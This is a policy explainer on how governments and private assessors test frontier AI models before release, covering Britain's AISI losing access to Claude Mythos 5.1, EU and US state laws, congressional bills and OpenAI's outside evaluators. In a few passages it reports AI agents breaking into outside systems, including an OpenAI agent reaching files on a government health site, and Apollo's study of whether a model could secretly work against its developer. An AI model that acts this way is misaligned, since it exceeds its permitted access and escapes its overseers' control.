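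The order is somewhat ambiguous about the director's role. Several agencies develop the tests and the threshold, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. On any of these readings the director has a great deal of control, because the NSA also helps write the tests.

Developers can't read the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government. The Food and Drug Administration, like many regulators, also sets the standards it applies, but a drug company can read those standards and go to court if the agency ignores them.

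The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. That experience makes it a very good judge of hacking ability, but the agency also has its own use for a model that finds unknown software flaws. A developer therefore has to trust it not to use the model for anything beyond the test. The order calls for limits on use, but any detailed limits are presumably in the unpublished framework.

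Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, nonprofits that do technical work for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for federal use. Liu also wants NIST, the center's parent agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

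The published criteria would cost little and address much of the worry about favouritism. The assessors would add some time and cost, but they could catch a badly designed test or a threshold that made no sense. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the research centers Liu names work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. An assessor who found that officials had ignored a result would still need the government's permission to tell anyone without a security clearance.

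## What happened when Washington asked labs to withhold models from Britain?

In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AISI. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request, and AISI was testing Google's newest model. It is still unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

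### Warnings before September

British access had looked fragile since June, when the US Commerce Department showed it could cancel that access in an evening. Its export controls, which took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, barred any foreign national from using them, "whether inside or outside of the United States", according to the order as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. On its face, that included AISI's British staff. Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

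RUSI linked the controls to Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier, in which President Trump invited developers to give the US government the first look at their most capable models. In July, researchers at Oxford told Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI, citing the export controls as an example of how quickly a foreign decision could end that access (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by then, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 later that month.

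### Mythos 5.1 stays in America

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had formed after launching the original Mythos, could use the new model, ITPro reported. Its relaxed safeguards made it the kind of model that AISI would want to examine. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organizations had access. It added that it was coordinating with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's later report.

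The Financial Times first reported that AISI had not received the model, although similar American organizations had. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. Some in Britain worried that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

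In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. In the passage quoted by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI says Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. This careful wording does not claim that AISI could test every such model.

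Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. This is compatible with the letter, because telling AISI who had the model didn't explain why British testers couldn't have it too.

MPs were finding it hard to question the institute directly. On September 7 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), does not mention Mythos 5.1. But AISI relies on the goodwill of labs and has little to gain from discussing a lab's refusal in public, so Parliament may have to press harder than usual to learn about one.

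### The reported request

Politico published its report on September 24. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. They said the request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also has a role in the classified US scheme.

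Business Standard wrote that an unnamed British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The Indian Express noted in October that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

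Later accounts made the request sound stricter than Politico had. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it a ban, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked testing bodies everywhere outside the United States. Politico had described a request to wait, under which a lab could still give AISI a model once the Americans had finished. AISI could then test the model before release if the lab delayed its launch long enough. If the lab launched immediately, AISI could use the public version like any other customer, but it would have lost its early access and perhaps its chance to see a version with fewer safeguards.

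It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC says it did, and so does Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the British and American reports. But Anthropic launched the model 23 days before Politico's story, and nobody has published the date of the request. If Washington made the request in late September, as Kommersant reports, it can't have caused a decision Anthropic had made by September 1. Politico was more careful, writing that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far.

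Some American influence is still likely. Anthropic had said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, and it had lost its best product for 18 days in June after a dispute with the same administration. A company in that position might ask Washington before sending a powerful hacking model abroad, or might act on its own guess about what Washington would say.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model. On September 22, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that AISI would not get these models, and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. That interpretation may be right, but both companies had already launched the models when Politico's story appeared, and neither answered Kelly's questions before publication.

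### Why Washington wanted the first look

The unnamed US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before its partners saw the models, and expected to go first "because they’re American companies". The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the surprise in London, but it could be true. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI had also submitted Astra for the classified American review. If the Americans saw it before the British, the policy would have been in force without AISI losing its early access. The policy would then have first become apparent with Mythos 5.1, because that model stayed inside the United States after its launch.

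The security reason has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and AISI recruits partly from British intelligence agencies. Even a close ally might keep such a flaw to itself for a while. But AISI normally uses a model on the developer's own computers and tells the developer what it finds, so a British test is much less risky than a release. Delaying the test is also bad for Americans, who use the same models, because it gives AISI less time to find holes in the safeguards before release.

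The request also came amid wider concern about AI agents. Agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and on September 23 Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health site. Politics may have played a part too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spent that week in New York promoting AISI and a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". But Mythos 5.1 had gone only to American organizations three weeks before Burnham's trip, so his speech there can't explain that decision.

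### The reversal

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without upsetting the White House. It credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

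Narayan announced the result the next day in London, in his first speech since joining the cabinet. He said the government had worked with Washington and the labs for several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. By saying "retain", he could claim a success without admitting that Britain had lost anything. The effort included talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan said the King's event had helped secure the result, NDTV Profit reported.

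He also said that AISI was now conducting "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google had said it would restrict the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, so AISI had access that ordinary customers did not. But AISI's access to Argon doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic did after the reversal, and those were the companies Politico had named as receiving the request. Kommersant, citing the Telegraph, says the new arrangement covers all three companies.

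On the day Narayan announced the arrangement, Bloomberg asked him how long it would last. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In his speech he promised more support for British AI and hardware, for which the government had set aside £1.6 billion by June. That money may help British companies, but it is unlikely to end AISI's dependence on American models any time soon. Even Google DeepMind, the leading lab based in Britain, belongs to an American company.

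The public evidence for the main events varies a lot in quality.

| Claim | Who said so | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it launched | AISI's letter; Anthropic's announcement | Yes |
| The White House asked labs to hold back new models | Politico's two sources; a British official | No, all unnamed |
| The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request | Politico's sources | No |
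| The request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | LBC; Kommersant | No, and the dates may not fit |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Partly: Narayan confirmed the access but not the earlier request |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October 12 | Narayan's speech | Yes |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It could have lasted longer, since the request may have predated Politico's story by weeks. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke.

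### Did AISI ever get Mythos 5.1?

No public statement settles the question. The government's silence is weak evidence either way, because officials often refuse to discuss individual models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, and Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

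The government makes exceptions when it has good news. Ministers or officials named Mythos and Fable in June, Astra in September and Argon in October. If AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1 by October 12, Narayan would have had good reason to say so, because everyone had been asking about that model. His silence suggests that AISI did not have it that day, though Anthropic may have handed it over later.

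The evidence on OpenAI is better. On December 1 AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had run with no safeguards. Ordinary customers can't do that, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating. Infosecurity Magazine described AISI as having "resumed" its tests of frontier models in October, but the institute had also paused its riskiest tests over the summer for unrelated reasons and restarted them by October 1.

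Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British firms become trusted private testers of AI and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. This would give AISI useful work the next time it is denied a model, but the British government would not learn from it what that model can do.

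### Whose consent does AISI need?

AISI formally needs only the developer's agreement to test a model, but in practice it also needs the US government not to object. Britain can offer a lab expert testing and good publicity, while the United States can offer contracts and can restrict the lab's exports overnight. If the two governments want different things, a lab will usually follow Washington, even if it would prefer to share its model with Britain. It can do so without breaking a contract, because its promise to Britain was voluntary. The companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 had already favoured the "home government" in testing.

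The events of June are better evidence for this than those of September. In June, Anthropic publicly disputed the export controls but still complied within hours. In September, nobody outside the company knew whether it wanted AISI to have Mythos 5.1. It probably did, or at least had no objection in principle, because it had shared Mythos and Fable with AISI earlier in the year, and AISI said it was still in daily contact with the company. But Anthropic has not explained its decision, and it could have had a commercial or security reason of its own.

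The quick reversal complicates this account. If access had depended only on American consent, and Britain had no influence over that consent, AISI might have waited much longer. Diplomacy probably helped, although the main evidence is a minister's speech and a newspaper report crediting the same minister, and Washington has not given its reasons. The Americans may also have finished testing the models they were worried about, in which case the request would have lapsed anyway, or the administration's view of safety work may have been changing. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international cooperation.

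AISI's expertise gave Narayan something to bargain with. According to the New York Times profile of the institute, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies use its findings to fix their products. AISI still works with the US center, and on the day of Narayan's speech it named the center as a partner in its research on frontier models. Britain also had some support in the industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation of AI.

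But AISI was just as useful to American companies in September, when the White House reportedly made its request. AISI's expertise gives Britain a good argument for access, but Washington can still refuse. Britain may soon have to make that argument again, because it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and Burnham plans to make common AI standards the main subject, the kind of project Trump has said he will resist.

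## What could make testing binding?

No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to give a government a frontier model before release. The European Union comes closest, because its officials can demand access to a model, fine the developer and have the model taken off the market. American states mostly require developers to disclose their own safety work. Congress has passed none of the several tougher bills before it. Private assessors have filled part of the gap at the companies' invitation.

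In this table, "refuse" means to refuse without breaking a law, and a question mark means the point is unresolved.

| Measure | Who tests | Before release? | Can a developer refuse? | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; the Commission can too | Developer yes, Commission usually after | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
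| California SB 53 | Developer | Disclosure by release | No | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Disclosure only | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | No, once a year | No | ? | 2028 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | No | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Ongoing reviews | No | Civil or criminal; suspension | Not passed |
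| National AI Charter Act | Government facilities | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Emergency shutdown | Outline only |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the company | Not specified | Yes | None | Auditor due by December 31, 2026 |
| OpenAI's agreements | Four private organisations | Some unreleased models | Yes | None | November 2026 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across the Union. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks. The Act's preamble says developers should do this in particular before a model's first release.

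The EU requires a test before release, but the developer runs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that goes a little further, though Meta has refused to sign. Signatories send the European Commission a safety report around the time of launch. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

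Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it suspects a systemic risk or if the developer's documents don't answer its questions. It can demand the source code as well as ordinary access to the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or recall it.

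AISI has none of these powers. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without sharing it first, the British institute could only wait. After a similar release today, a European official could demand access the next day, though millions of people would already be using the model.

The Act also covers only models that companies put on the European market. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model was probably outside the Commission's reach, as it was outside AISI's. A developer that dislikes the rules can launch late in Europe or not at all. The law therefore gives Europeans some protection from a model on sale there, but little warning of one that an American company has not released there.

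### The American states

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models that take in more than $500 million a year must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. This gives legal force to a promise that the companies made in Seoul and that Google was slow to keep, but a company can still comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

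New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures from January 2027 and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law that is closer to California's and doesn't include that ban.

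Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards, starting in 2028. An annual audit is a poor substitute for a test before release, because developers launch models much more often than once a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. An auditor who visited every January would have audited all three after customers had used them for months.

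The value of an audit also depends on who does it. In October 2026 California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. None of the state laws lets officials examine a model before release.

States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make a company more careful next time, but a court usually considers a model only after something has gone wrong.

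### The bills in Congress

The most direct proposal is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has secure computers. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part and giving the department the information it asked for. The model would not have to pass the tests, and the bill leaves Congress to decide later whether a bad result should block release.

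In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the elections. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to start again.

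The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have written the US center into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. The center would have evaluated AI systems and issued voluntary guidelines. The act would have protected the center from a Commerce secretary who wanted to close it, but it would not have required developers to send it their models.

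The draft was stricter about private audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers would also have had to publish their risk assessment results before each release. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

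Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan then split their draft into smaller bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23. That bill would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess developers, and would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

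Senate leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a similar idea that would let the Commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They also debated a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court.

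A bill reported in October has much the same design. According to Mehr News Agency, relaying Reuters and Politico, the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a judge to stop the model. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Anthropic said the bill highlighted ideas the company had proposed earlier in the year.

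Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to bring a bill to a vote but not to make it law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump said in September that existing laws were adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules.

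The election also changed the bargain behind the FRONTIER Act. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency, a ban the tech industry badly wants. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards even if no catastrophe was imminent. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

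Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has outlined the broadest plan. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. It would also require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

Compulsory audits look much more likely than Jayapal's tests. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo said at the conference where Obernolte spoke that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits. No comparable coalition supports compulsory government tests before release.

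### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law and make AISI an independent body. Neither had happened by September 2026, when a government update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

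A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with AI's effect on human rights, a much broader subject than unreleased models, so a bill could satisfy the committee without giving AISI the power to demand access.

The government has some reason to hesitate. AISI has had earlier and better access than almost any other foreign tester by being useful to the labs, and a developer forced to cooperate might do the minimum. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a lab could more easily delay a launch there. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling there. It would have been more useful with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google didn't share before the launch, though it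 could have.

### The White House Accord

The US administration has so far preferred company audits to government tests. In the one-page White House Accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

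National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists what the accord leaves out. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for their work. It doesn't require anyone to publish a report, name an agency to check compliance or set a penalty. It also doesn't say what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

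The companies agreed to deadlines for the Accord when they met administration officials on December 3. According to CNA, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by January 31, wording that would let a company miss the date without breaking its commitment.

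These deadlines improve on the original page because a reporter can ask in January whether Meta has an auditor. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House had no such dates. But the auditor's main task under the Accord is to check whether the company's controls work, while AISI tries to make the model do something dangerous. An auditor could correctly report that a company's monitoring was running as designed and never learn that the model could take over a corporate network.

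### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI offered the fullest example of private testing on November 16, 2026, when it announced agreements with four organisations. It linked the agreements to the Accord, but Sam Altman had already promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and OpenAI's own description in ITPro give the main terms:

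- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer visit planned for early 2027.
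- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In some ways this is deeper access than either government institute is known to have. AISI usually gets a nearly finished model and sends it questions. Depending on the task, the assessors can see training data, earlier versions of a model, source code and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. Bad behaviour that appears during training may not show in the final model, so METR could find things that a government tester with a week of ordinary access would miss.

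The assessors also face considerable restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for access to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

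Publication is limited too. OpenAI can ask Apollo to black out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which is a sensible safeguard because readers will at least know where to be suspicious. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

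Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent inquiry would not give OpenAI so much control over its scope. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the main facts are not in dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

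Private testers had worked under restrictive terms before. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. But it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's.

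A government institute is independent in a different way, because taxpayers fund it and it doesn't need a developer's business. It can also draw on secrets that a nonprofit will never see. But AISI and the US center answer to politicians, and both still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. OpenAI could end an assessor's contract or stop sending models to AISI, and neither kind of tester can make it delay a release.

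Among the four, Goodfire has the role that looks least like an audit. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may greatly improve OpenAI's models, but an organisation that helps build a product is badly placed to certify it.

### Arguments for voluntary access

A law can make testing compulsory without prescribing particular tests. Andrew Freedman, the head of the nonprofit Fathom (2026), supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent review and let licensed reviewers choose their own methods. He says the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and warns against freezing perfect rules in place. A 2024 law that required capture-the-flag puzzles, for example, would have been nearly useless two years later. Supporters of voluntary testing usually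 start with speed too, but a law that leaves the methods open addresses that concern.

Voluntary tests are also quick partly because the developer sets the timetable. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its September 2025 launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had two weeks to test one of OpenAI's programming models that November. A legal minimum of a month would slow releases, but it would give extra weeks to testers who have repeatedly said they ran out of time.

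A better argument against binding tests is that they could damage trust, since a company may be less helpful to a body that can punish it. Early access helped American testers understand ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They found two weaknesses that they at first thought were harmless, but they kept looking and found that an attacker could combine them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, in an attack that worked about half the time.

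Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, says outside auditors were haggling with the company over small improvements in access even after Altman's public promise. "Why are we having these conversations at all?" he asked his colleagues. Balesni has a grievance against his former employer, but the published terms fit his account. Testers can get more access than the law requires when a company trusts them, but a voluntary agreement doesn't guarantee them any access without that trust.

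OpenAI also values governments' classified expertise in national security. This is a strong reason to have government testers as well as private ones, but it does little to justify making the tests optional. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide for classified tests and require developers to take part.

A law would also have to define which models it covers, which is difficult. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of tech companies, warned at a December panel that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure of their duties (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could solve this by matching the strongest state protections in one national law. Thresholds based on training computation are crude, and a clever company may build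 a dangerous model below any of them. Voluntary agreements have the same problem of definition. In 2025, OpenAI decided by itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Under a law, companies and the government could at least argue in court over whether a model was covered.

### Arguments for compulsion

OpenAI now makes the argument for equal treatment. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals were working to comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Voluntary testing creates the same problem, because a lab that spends a month with the testers gives its competitors a month's advantage.

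President Trump, who is suspicious of such appeals, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the alarm was a hoax. Companies may want a rule that binds everybody because they can't safely slow down alone, but they may also expect to write it. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, and the reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law modelled on those would meet less resistance from the industry. The companies' influence is a reason to read the bill carefully, but it doesn't solve the problem that no company can safely slow down alone.

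Developers can't easily solve that problem among themselves either. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow down. Rivals that agreed to hold back their models until AISI had finished testing might face the same accusation. If a law required the delay, they wouldn't need an agreement.

Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, expects oversight of AI to develop through dialogue, with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models. Lori Trahan objected that his task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, the Hindustan Times reported. Clayton's examples support her point, because Congress created both agencies and their powers don't depend on who wins the next election.

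Laws can be fragile too. The audit rules in Trahan's own June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year freeze on state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". An unsympathetic president could also leave a testing body without a director or enough staff, but would find it harder to release developers from a duty that Congress had imposed.

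Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to have real power over releases because they don't think industry's own evaluations are enough. Speaker Johnson replies that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Delaying a release has drawbacks. Defenders of computer networks want the best models as soon as they can get them, and an official who blocks a harmless model rarely gets blamed for it.

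The US government can already stop a model, as its sudden export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed, so the practical choice is between that kind of power and one with published conditions. Under the October bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. That might protect a developer from a hasty order, but Fathom wants officials to be able to act before a danger is imminent, so it would probably find the standard too high.
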